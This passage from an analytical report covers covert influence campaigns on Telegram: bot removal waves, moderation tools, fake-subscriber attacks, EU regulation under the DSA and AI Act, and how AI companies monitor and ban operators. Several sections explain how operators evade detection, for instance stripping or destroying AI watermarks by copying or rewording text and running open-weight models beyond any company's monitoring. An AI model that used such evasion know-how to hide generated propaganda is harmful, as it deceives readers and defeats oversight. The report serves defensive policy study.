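French police arrested Pavel Durov in August 2024, in a case about illegal activity on Telegram. Within weeks, the company had changed several of its public commitments. It had said that it might give the authorities a user's information only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. The new policy covers other crimes too, according to Open Terms Archive's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism*. Telegram also widened its list of forbidden activities to include conduct that most countries treat as illegal.

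Telegram removed a statement from its help pages that it didn't moderate private and group chats, and added instructions for reporting illegal content, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram publishes clearer instructions on how to report illegal content*. *Enhanced Moderation of Telegram Search* reports that Telegram also began moderating search results and opened a bot for reporting searches that led to undesirable material. A year earlier, Telegram had started to take inflated subscriber counts into account in search.

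Telegram also worked more with outside organisations. Between 16 September and 22 October 2024, the Dutch organisation Offlimits sent it 17,554 new reports of child abuse material, more than Telegram had received from its four main partners in the first half of that year. Telegram says it banned all of that content immediately. It has a similar arrangement with ETIDAL, a centre for combating extremism, for terrorist material, but lists no partner that reports covert influence operations.

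Blocking also increased. www1.ru puts the 2025 total at almost 2.7 times that of 2024. The arrest may explain part of the rise, but so could the new AI moderation tools Telegram introduced in early 2024, before the arrest.

Critics of the Russian government worried that Telegram would extend the cooperation to Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Telegram accused of removing popular news channel at Russia's request* (2025) covered the reported removal of the news channel VChK-OGPU. A Russian court had earlier fined Telegram 4 million roubles for failing to delete it and 22 other channels. Prosecutors had objected to an uncensored picture of the Islamic State flag in VChK-OGPU's coverage of a prison hostage crisis.

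In the summer of 2025 Telegram blocked at least ten channels that carried out open-source investigations, which can expose covert networks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telegram blocks data leak channel publishing correspondence of high-ranking Russian officials* (2025). That August Durov announced bans for publishing private information and for extortion, and said the company had "undeniable evidence" that owners had posted defamatory material and deleted it for money. This kind of extortion does happen on Telegram, and blocking it would protect its victims. But Novaya Gazeta Europe also mentions reports that Telegram deleted more than 373,000 posts or channels in April 2025 alone at the request of Roskomnadzor, the Russian censorship agency. If Telegram did cooperate on that scale, it didn't satisfy the Russian authorities, who blocked the app the following year.

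### Two waves of removals

The best public evidence of what Telegram does about comment bots comes from the study of occupied Ukraine, which followed 3,634 accounts for fifteen months. DFRLab and OpenMinds found two occasions when many of them stopped at once:

| Date | Accounts that stopped | New accounts that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 April 2024 | 208 | at least 110, around the same time |
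| 3 September 2024 | 124 | 159, on 5 and 6 September |

After the first wave, the operators replaced about half of the accounts they had lost. Within three days of the second, they had more accounts than before, which suggests that they kept spare accounts or could open them in bulk.

Telegram didn't announce either wave, so the researchers inferred the removals from how many accounts fell silent at once. Removal is a more likely cause than a fault in the operators' own software, because Telegram marked many of the missing accounts as deleted. The first wave came more than four months before Durov's arrest and the second came ten days after it, so Telegram was already removing bots without pressure from the French case.

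The removals also did little for people reading older posts. Four of the five bots that crowded the comments under the Enerhodar post were gone by May 2025, but their comments stay up unless an administrator deletes them, so a resident who scrolls back will still see what looks like a majority view.

### Why the quieter accounts survive

The account @nieucqanoberr posted 1,391 comments on its only active day. DFRLab also mentions seven accounts that posted more than 1,000 comments in a day and thinks Telegram may have removed them. Most of the bots that stayed active posted much less.

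When users press the "Report spam" button, moderators review the messages and may temporarily limit the account. Telegram explains in its manual for support volunteers that moderators decline most reports and that a first limit is short. According to Telegram Info, an unofficial guide, a single complaint can sometimes be enough to restrict a new account, while older accounts can withstand several.

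Thousands of people can report an account that comments in 65 channels in a day, and its speed alone marks it as automated. Far fewer can report an account that posts fifty comments, and a moderator who receives a report about one sees an unpleasant opinion about Zelensky, which breaks no rule. To see that the comment is fake, the moderator would have to look at the account's other comments and at the accounts that post alongside it.

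A daily limit would have to be very strict to hurt operators. Twenty-eight accounts posting 50 comments a day, the study's median, can match what @nieucqanoberr wrote, and each account costs less than a dollar. An operator who expects to lose accounts quickly may also prefer to post heavily from each one in a single day, because an account posting at the median rate has to last 28 days to write as much.

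Telegram has better information than comment counts because it can see the phone number behind each account and the software it uses, which researchers reading the comments can't. Fifty accounts that registered in the same hour with numbers from one supplier should look suspicious to the company even if they post little and break no rules. The Moldovan network's bots kept coming back, which suggests that Telegram doesn't make full use of such clues or that operators have learned to hide them.

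### What an owner can do

Telegram's terms for content creators require owners to moderate their own communities. Owners must immediately remove forbidden material and the users who post it, and must appoint more administrators if they can't keep up. If outsiders have abused a community that doesn't itself break the rules, Telegram may close it temporarily while the administrators clean it up. But since political comments from fake accounts aren't forbidden, owners have no duty to remove them.

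The comments under a channel's posts appear in a linked discussion group, so owners can use the tools that Telegram gives group administrators. They can delete comments, ban users, and report them to Telegram as spam. They can also require people to join the group before commenting, approve new members by hand, set a minimum wait between each person's messages, or install a labelled bot that deletes comments containing links or certain words.

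The known networks show how far each of these would go:

- **A filter for links** would have caught the Moldovan comments that promoted the video about Sandu, but those were only 6% of the network's total.
- **A filter for words** does badly against varied text. Banning the word "farce" would have removed only 18 of the 95 bot comments about election fraud under one Moldovan post.
- **A minimum wait** stops floods in one place. With a wait of one minute, the account that left 2,815 comments under a single post could have written no more than 1,440 in a day. But @nieucqanoberr averaged one comment every 39 minutes in each channel it visited, slower than many real people in a lively argument.
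- **Approving members by hand** costs the operator time, but the owner has to judge strangers by names and photos that anyone can change.

Reading every comment is practical, at least in small channels. The Moldovan figures imply an average of about 70 comments a day in each channel, nine of them written by bots. At the one to three seconds per message that Kireev and colleagues needed, a practised moderator could read 70 in under four minutes, though today's better-written comments would take longer to judge. Readovka's comments, roughly 13,000 a day in 2023, would take between four and eleven hours. In either case someone has to be available all day, because people will already have seen a comment that isn't deleted until the evening.

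### Should owners close their comments?

In the analysis reprinted by the Kyiv Post, OpenMinds concluded from the Moldovan campaign that channel owners do better to close their comments or moderate them strictly than to hunt for individual bots, especially when AI makes the comments convincing. Many owners had already closed theirs, as only 88 of the 253 Moldovan channels had open comments.

Strict moderation is less certain to help than closing comments, because OpenMinds compared existing channels and didn't test a change of policy. Most of the bot comments were in channels that criticised Sandu and had no moderation. The lack of moderation may have attracted the bots, but the operators may also have chosen those channels for their politics. Moderators may also have deleted some bot comments before OpenMinds could record them, so well-moderated channels may have received more than it counted.

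Closing comments also has a drawback that OpenMinds doesn't weigh. Readers can no longer use them to correct a false post, ask whether the water is back on, or find out that a neighbour disagrees with the channel too. Where bots are used to keep people quiet, closing comments silences those people more thoroughly. Deleting all earlier comments, as @moldovalibera did, has the same drawback.

Some owners also have more reason than others to act against bots. A neutral news channel loses credibility when bots take over its discussions, while a channel that already campaigns against Sandu gains busier posts and agreeable comments. If neutral owners close their comment sections and partisan owners don't, most of the remaining open discussion on Telegram will be in the channels that bot operators prefer.

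Small channels, with about 70 comments a day, can probably keep comments open and have someone read them. Larger ones could open comments only under some posts, or close them in the weeks before a vote, when the Moldovan network was most active. An owner who closes comments altogether can still collect questions and tips through a labelled bot and publish a selection. This would leave comment bots without an audience, but readers could no longer debate with one another.

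### Fake subscribers as a weapon

Closing comments doesn't protect a channel from fake subscribers. Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026) describes jumps in subscriber counts at several independent Russian outlets in September 2026. The investigative outlet Important Stories (iStories) gained 10,000 subscribers in a few days, most of them inactive accounts with computer-generated names and no pictures. TV Rain, Novaya Gazeta, Ostorozhno Novosti, Astra, Meduza itself and the politician Boris Nadezhdin reported similar surges.

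Operators usually buy subscribers to make their own channels look popular. TV Rain suggested that in this case someone was buying them for other people's channels, in order to complain about inflated numbers and get the channels blocked before the State Duma elections. Important Stories said it had seen a similar influx after publishing an investigation into sex trafficking.

Telegram's rules could let someone harm a rival's channel by buying it fake subscribers. The company can withhold advertising income from a channel with fake activity, whether the owner or a third party arranged it, and it also factors inflated counts into search. These penalties make sense against owners who cheat, but anyone who can afford a few thousand fake accounts can try to trigger them. Owners can't easily prove that they didn't buy the subscribers themselves.

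RT's Russian-language channel and Vladimir Solovyov's saw the same influx, which complicates the theory. Someone may have included them as cover, or the accounts may have been joining popular channels to look like real users before doing something else. Meduza found no clear explanation, and its report mentions no response from Telegram.

### Telegram starts recommending channels

Telegram's lack of a home feed long held covert channels back, but on 2 December 2026 Durov launched a news feed (Meduza, *The day has come*, 2026). One tab shows every post from the channels a user follows, in order. The other, "For You", mixes these with recommended posts from channels the user doesn't follow. Only paying Premium subscribers have the feed so far, and Telegram hasn't announced when others will get it.

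Telegram can leave a suspicious channel online but not recommend it in the feed, which is milder than blocking it. Durov promised that the feed would favour "educational, inspiring, and original content". This should disadvantage channels that copy one another word for word, but not necessarily those that reword what they copy.

Two features of the "For You" feed may help covert networks. The feed makes a forwarded post look like an original post from the channel that shared it, so readers are less likely to notice that several channels have the same source. It also translates posts automatically into the language of the user's device, so an operator who writes only in Russian could reach a reader in Berlin or Chisinau without hiring a translator or using a language model.

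Advertising executives interviewed by Ostorozhno Novosti expect the feed to bring channels more readers and to reward clickbait. If they are right, a new channel will depend less on its existing subscribers and more on how Telegram's software ranks its posts, and operators will have a reason to use their fake accounts to manipulate that ranking.

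## What can governments and AI companies change?

Telegram's rules don't forbid covert political campaigns, so pressure to act against them has to come from outside the company. Governments can regulate the platform, block channels or the whole app, and make fake accounts harder to open. AI companies can stop the people running these campaigns from using their models.

### Telegram and the 45 million threshold

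The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires every platform to let users report illegal content and to deal with those reports. Stricter rules apply to "very large online platforms", which the European Commission designates once they have an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining VLOP* that designation is based on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

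The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, last updated on 6 November 2026, doesn't include Telegram. Telegram had 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). It hasn't given an exact number since. When an update fell due that August, the company said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha (2024) reported that the Commission's research centre had begun its own check of the figure, and that officials argued withholding the number already broke the DSA. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* again says "significantly fewer" for February 2026.

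Telegram needed to grow by only about 10% from 41 million EU users to reach the 45 million threshold. Durov put its worldwide audience at 900 million in March 2024 and at more than 1 billion a year later, a rise of about 11%. The same growth in the EU would have brought it to roughly 45.5 million. Telegram may have grown faster elsewhere, so this can't serve as an estimate of its EU audience, but it is a reason to ask for the current number.

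Whether Telegram qualifies as a Very Large Online Platform also depends on who counts as a user. In January 2026 the European Commission gave WhatsApp that designation because its Channels feature had passed the threshold (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). By the same logic, Telegram's total would include users of its channels and public groups but not of its private chats. Telegram says that some "non-essential elements" of its service may qualify as online platforms, but many people use the app mainly for news.

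Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón note that the Commission's non-binding guidance counts anyone who sees content on a platform. Anyone can read a public Telegram channel without subscribing, so a count of active accounts could miss many readers. The Commission could settle the method with a binding rule but hasn't done so. It also doesn't have to rely on a company's own figure, and its list shows that it determined the numbers for the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat itself.

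Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, has asked the Commission to designate Telegram, citing recent threats against Estonian schools and an independent count that put the platform clearly above the threshold, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*.

### What would designation require?

Rijo lists the extra duties of a very large platform: assessing systemic risks, paying for independent audits, offering a choice of recommendation system, keeping an archive of advertisements and giving researchers access to data.

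Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón care most about the risk assessment. The nineteen-channel network they studied posts nothing illegal, so Telegram can leave it alone. If Telegram were designated a very large online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, it would have to assess the risk from such coordinated manipulation and take steps to reduce it.

Access to data might matter just as much. Telegram publishes no list of the fake accounts it has removed. The DSA lets approved researchers apply for a very large platform's non-public data. They could ask for lists of removed accounts or signs that many accounts came from one supplier. But this access is for research on risks in the EU, so a study of Moldova or occupied Ukraine might not qualify.

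Giving users a choice of recommendation system would change little, because Telegram's new feed already has a tab that shows posts in chronological order. But the feed has made part of Telegram's DSA guidance out of date. In August 2026, the guidance still said that Telegram used no algorithms to suggest more of what users might like.

Designation doesn't guarantee quick results. The Commission designated X in April 2023, yet Operation Overload was still spreading its fake videos about German politicians mainly on X in the summer of 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, not for carrying an influence operation. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data about the Romanian elections, and twelve days later it opened proceedings. Almost two years on, the Commission listed no fine against TikTok.

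The DSA also applies only within the EU. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) notes in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* that candidate countries in the Western Balkans don't have to apply it. Moldova is a candidate too, so designating Telegram would not directly protect the readers there who saw the 62,229 bot comments. It would help them only if Telegram changed its practice everywhere, which may be easier than running separate systems for each region.

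### What Belgium can do now

Telegram is a British Virgin Islands company, but its legal representative for the EU is in Brussels, so the Belgian telecoms regulator, BIPT, supervises it under the DSA (Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*).

BIPT has real power over terrorist content under a separate EU law. A platform must remove such material within an hour of receiving an order, or risk a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. BIPT learned of 454 such orders against Telegram in 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation, according to *Belgian watchdog checking Telegram for EU anti-terror compliance* (Kroet, 2025). Telegram said that it handled the requests within an hour and had removed 549 items that year. To use these orders, authorities must be able to point to a specific illegal post, and a covert network may not contain one.

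Belgium has had much less to do under the DSA. BIPT's *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act* for 2025 mentions eight orders from other EU countries, all about the same provider with a representative in Belgium. Four concerned illegal content and four demanded information about users. The report doesn't name the provider, but Telegram is the obvious candidate. BIPT also sent out questions that year about how EU user numbers are calculated.

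Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón want BIPT to check whether Telegram meets its existing duties. Platforms must record their moderation decisions in a public EU database. In the 180 days before 23 July 2026, Telegram recorded about 12,000, while WhatsApp Channels recorded more than 194,000. Telegram says it blocked over 19 million groups and channels worldwide in the first half of the year, so nearly all of its blocking is missing from the database. Much of this gap may be lawful, because the database covers only the EU and the DSA exempts bulk commercial spam from the reporting rule. A regulator could ask Telegram how much of the gap these exceptions explain.

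### Why covert operators ignore AI labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is a separate rule for generated content. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

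Companies that offer AI systems must put a machine-readable mark on what the systems generate. People and organisations that publish this content must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, the duty to label text applies only where there was no human review or editorial control.

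On paper, the rule covers companies outside the EU whose output reaches people inside it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, adds that open-source systems are not exempt, and that someone who shares a political deepfake on social media can't avoid the rule by calling it a private activity.

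The posts that a Russian operator generated for the covert German-language channel "Lahme Ente" appear to be text on matters of public interest, so they should carry a label. But the label would reveal what the operator is trying to hide. A regulator could fine the operator only after identifying it, and would then have to collect the money in Russia. An operator already using a false nationality risks little more by leaving out the label. It is less clear whether comments need one, since a fake resident complaining under a post may not be informing the public.

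The hidden marks don't depend on the operator's honesty, but they are easy to lose. Copying text into Telegram strips any information attached to the original file. A mark can also be a statistical pattern in word choice, but a short comment contains too little text for software to detect one. Rewording the comment with another model would probably destroy the pattern.

Images have similar problems. Researchers found none of Black Forest Labs' identifying metadata in the Operation Overload pictures they checked. The company has since signed a voluntary code on how to comply with Article 50. The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make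 open-weight models that anyone can download and run, are not on the list. Even if the maker of an open-weight model signs, a user who runs the model privately can often remove the code that adds the mark.

Article 50 is more useful against identifiable businesses based in the EU, such as a company that runs automated news channels for advertising income. But if honest publishers label their AI-written text, readers may wrongly assume that all unlabelled text was written by people.

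### The French case against Durov

After Pavel Durov's arrest in August 2024, French magistrates placed him under formal investigation over crimes that other people had allegedly committed on Telegram, including drug trafficking and the sharing of child abuse images. They also accused the company of refusing to give information to investigators. The case does not cover covert political campaigns.

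The investigation was still open in July 2026, when magistrates questioned Durov for the fourth time, according to KP.UA. InternetUA's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026) reported that the session lasted more than six hours and that his lawyers said investigators had still produced no evidence for the accusations.

Telegram changed several of its policies within weeks of Durov's arrest, which suggests that a personal threat to its founder can make the company act quickly. Such pressure is hard for outsiders to monitor. On the day of Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, Durov claimed that French intelligence had approached him through an intermediary a year earlier and asked him to remove certain Moldovan channels. He said that Telegram removed a few that broke its rules, then refused a second list because nearly all the channels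 on it were legitimate. He also claimed that the intermediary had offered to put in a good word with the judge. French officials dismissed the story. Durov has an obvious interest in discrediting the investigation, and he produced no documents.

Other governments can use the same kind of legal pressure for different ends. Russia charged Durov with facilitating terrorism in July 2026, the same month he was questioned in Paris for the fourth time.

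### Blocking channels, or the whole app

Governments have restricted Telegram to very different degrees.

| Government | What it restricts | What people can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Telegram on official devices, since September 2024 | The whole app on private phones |
| Moldova | Particular channels and bots, with Telegram's cooperation | Other channels and their comment sections |
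| European Union | Channels of sanctioned Russian media | Copies under new names, and channels that repeat the content |
| Russia | The whole app, since early 2026 | The app, for those who can get round the block |

Ukraine's restriction covers officials, soldiers and workers in critical infrastructure, with exceptions for people who need Telegram for their jobs. The government imposed it out of fear that Russian intelligence could read messages and locate users. The restriction has no effect on comment bots, and most urban Ukrainians still use Telegram. A bill that members of parliament introduced in March 2024 is more relevant to influence operations. It would require platforms like Telegram to disclose their ownership and funding to the broadcasting regulator on request. These disclosures would not identify who runs an anonymous channel.

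Before Moldova's October 2024 referendum on joining the EU, police announced that Telegram had blocked channels and a chatbot linked to the fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor. The chatbot was part of an alleged scheme to pay people to vote against membership. Vote-buying is a crime, so the authorities had a much clearer case than they would have against comments that make false accusations about the president, such as that she causes rain.

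EU sanctions forbid the distribution of named Russian state outlets. In 2024 Estonia sent the Belgian regulator an order to remove sanctioned Russian channels that were still accessible on Telegram, according to *First annual activity report on DSA implementation in Belgium* (Hermanns, 2025). Vlahčević Lisinski cites research by Ukraine's Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law which found that Telegram had blocked some of these channels only partially and others not at all. Duplicate channels with altered names carried the same content. Because the sanctions apply to outlets, someone has to find each copy and establish that it belongs to a sanctioned outlet before the ban can be enforced against it.

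Russia offers the best test of blocking a whole app. Its first block of Telegram, from 2018 to 2020, failed, and the authorities lifted it. The 2026 block has been more effective. Telegram's daily reach in Russia and the share of people getting news from it both roughly halved within months, though many people kept the app.

Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017. The political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko found in a 2022 study that activity on the network fell sharply even among pro-Russian users, who could have got round the block fairly easily. Inconvenience alone can therefore shrink an audience. But people also move to other platforms. Shor's television channel TV6 carried on through Telegram after Moldova suspended its licence, and Telegram became a main outlet for Kremlin messages in Latvia after that country banned Russian state television.

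### The free-expression objection

Blocking Telegram also cuts off its independent channels. Meduza, TV Rain, Novaya Gazeta, Astra and Important Stories all have channels on it, and they have few other ways to reach readers in Russia. Blocking the whole app there hurts independent journalism more than state propaganda, which still has television.

Narrower powers are also risky, because once Telegram has a procedure for removing channels at one government's request, other governments will want to use it too. Russia's fine over VChK-OGPU, for example, looked like an ordinary measure against extremism because the news channel had shown an Islamic State flag.

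Supporters of regulation can reply that rules against fake accounts needn't depend on what the accounts write. A rule that forbids one operator from posing as hundreds of residents applies equally to pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian bots. This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide which accounts are fake, and even good detectors flag some real people as fake. Such a law would therefore need a right of appeal and published error rates.

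Banning Telegram on official devices raises the least concern, since an employer can decide what its staff install on work phones. Removing a channel that runs a vote-buying scheme is also easy to defend. The hardest measure to defend is blocking the whole app in a country where other independent media have closed.

### SIM farms and identity checks

The trade in verification codes relies on racks of SIM cards known as SIM farms. In April 2025 the British government announced a ban on possessing or supplying this equipment without a legitimate reason, mainly to reduce fraud. Six months later Europol described a police operation in Latvia against a service with about 40,000 active SIM cards. Customers had used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts.

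Closing one large service removes many phone numbers at once, but other services can replace it. Researchers could check whether such measures work by tracking the prices of verification codes, which the Cambridge index records daily. If the British ban works, codes for British numbers should become more expensive than codes for numbers from similar countries.

Identity rules for SIM cards already seem to raise the price of verification codes, since codes for Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive. But one country's rules don't affect operators who can use numbers from another. Because Telegram users can hide their phone numbers, a bot posing as a Russian can use a foreign one.

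Even a worldwide increase in account prices would have a modest effect on a well-funded operation. At Japan's average price across all platforms, the 584 accounts in the Moldovan network would have cost about $2,900 instead of $520, which is less than one employee's pay over the campaign. Higher prices would do more to hurt small commercial operators and anyone who loses accounts every few days.

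The two kinds of rule affect privacy very differently. Few ordinary customers need a machine that holds dozens of SIM cards, so a ban on SIM farms hardly affects them. Compulsory registration links every phone number to a name, which makes it easier for the authorities to find the person behind a Telegram account. Residents of occupied Ukraine depend on Russian phone companies, and those who reply to a bot with a complaint could be in danger if the authorities identify them. Bot operators can avoid being identified by registering cards under other people's names, but most critics of an occupying power can't.

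### How OpenAI finds operators, and what its bans achieve

An AI company can see both a request and the resulting post. OpenAI's investigators look at what a suspicious user asked its models to write, search public platforms for the same text, and then examine the accounts that posted it. They traced the comments on three Telegram channels about the REST Media article to one ChatGPT user this way.

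When OpenAI bans a user, it closes only the ChatGPT account. The Telegram channel stays online with its subscribers, and the operator can switch to another model.

- **Stop News**, the Russian video operation, used far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it.
- **The campaign against Sanae Takaichi** apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.
- **Bad Grammar** lost its access to OpenAI's models by May 2024. If the same people ran the "OrdinAIry People" accounts, which Graphika found late that year, the ban cost them a few months at most.

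Bans are more effective when the company also publishes its evidence or shares it. OpenAI's reports named channels that nobody else had connected to an operation, such as the tiny "Nachhall von Helgoland". Its information about the International Burke Institute, the fake community of experts, led Meta to act against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. A banned user can open another ChatGPT account the same day, but it may be harder to pass a channel off as local news once the press has linked it to Russia.

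### Why monitoring deters so little

When AI companies monitor their models and ban operators, they raise the operators' costs, because the operators have to open new accounts and take time to disguise them. But Micah Musser's 2023 cost analysis, which compared AI-written posts with handwritten ones, found that this extra cost can deter very little once a usable open-weight model exists, since its maker can't monitor or ban anyone who runs it privately.

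The reasoning follows from his formula for the cost of a published post. Suppose that monitoring adds an average of m dollars to the cost of each draft. A post then costs:

(w/(αL) + c + m) / p

Here w/(αL) is the cost of having a person check a draft, c is the cost of generating it, and p is the share of drafts good enough to publish. The operator will accept a higher m only until another method becomes cheaper.

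1. In the earlier worked example, with half the drafts usable and no monitoring, a post cost about 20 cents.
2. If the only alternative is a human writer at 44 cents, monitoring can add up to 24 cents before the operator gives up the model.
3. Now suppose an operator can use an open-weight model that is somewhat worse, with 40% of its drafts usable. A post costs about 25 cents, so the operator will switch once monitoring adds more than 5 cents.
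4. If the open-weight model is as good and as cheap to run, the operator can switch at no extra cost.

The 40% is an illustration, not one of Musser's estimates. For the 62,229 Moldovan comments, the maximum that monitoring could have cost the operator would fall from about $15,000 to about $3,000. The real maximum was probably even lower, because nobody seems to have checked those comments and a 120-character insult doesn't require the best model on the market.

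The formula treats monitoring only as a drawback, though, and leaves out what investigators learn from it. The people behind Rybar and the Burke Institute were still using ChatGPT long after OpenAI began publishing reports about operators like them. Free alternatives existed, but ChatGPT may have been easier to use or better at foreign languages. Each operator who chooses ChatGPT gives investigators a chance to find the whole network. Strict monitoring may reduce this benefit by driving careful operators to other tools.

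### Models that no company can watch

Some operators already use AI models where AI companies cannot see them. In an internal status report, the user behind the campaign against Takaichi mentioned models running on the operation's own computers. This is good evidence because the user had no reason to write the report for outsiders, though reports to superiors can exaggerate. The New York Times investigation of Iranian and Chinese fake accounts also supports this conclusion.

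The evidence about Russia is thinner. Vlahčević Lisinski writes that OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found Russian-linked operators using the Chinese model DeepSeek. In its 2025 description of Stop News, its main Russian case involving other companies' tools, OpenAI doesn't identify the models that made the footage. DeepSeek also runs an online service, so a report of its use doesn't show that the operators ran the model on their own machines.

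Many people use open-weight models through a company that rents out computing power. Such a company could look for signs of abuse and close accounts, much as OpenAI does. No company can do this when the people behind an influence operation run a model on their own hardware. Governments could restrict the release of future models, but they can't recall the ones that people have already downloaded, and those can write Telegram comments well enough.

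### Sharing what each company knows

AI companies and Telegram hold different parts of the evidence. OpenAI can establish that one user generated the comments on four Telegram accounts, but only Telegram has those accounts' registration details. If OpenAI shared the four account names, Telegram could look for other accounts with matching registration details. It might then remove hundreds at once, including accounts that used an open-weight model.

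An AI company would need to give Telegram only public usernames, links and posting times, and could keep its users' private conversations to itself. Telegram should treat this information as a lead, not as proof, because real people also paste AI-written text into comments. Without any change in the law, Telegram could work with an outside partner against influence operations, as it already does against child abuse and terrorism. If the Commission designated Telegram, it could press for such a partnership as a way to reduce risk.

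On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine, bringing OpenAI under the DSA's strictest rules. These rules normally take effect four months after designation. Because they apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, they may affect the sources it cites, such as copies of Russian state media on Pravda network sites, more than the comments that people running influence operations ask it to write.
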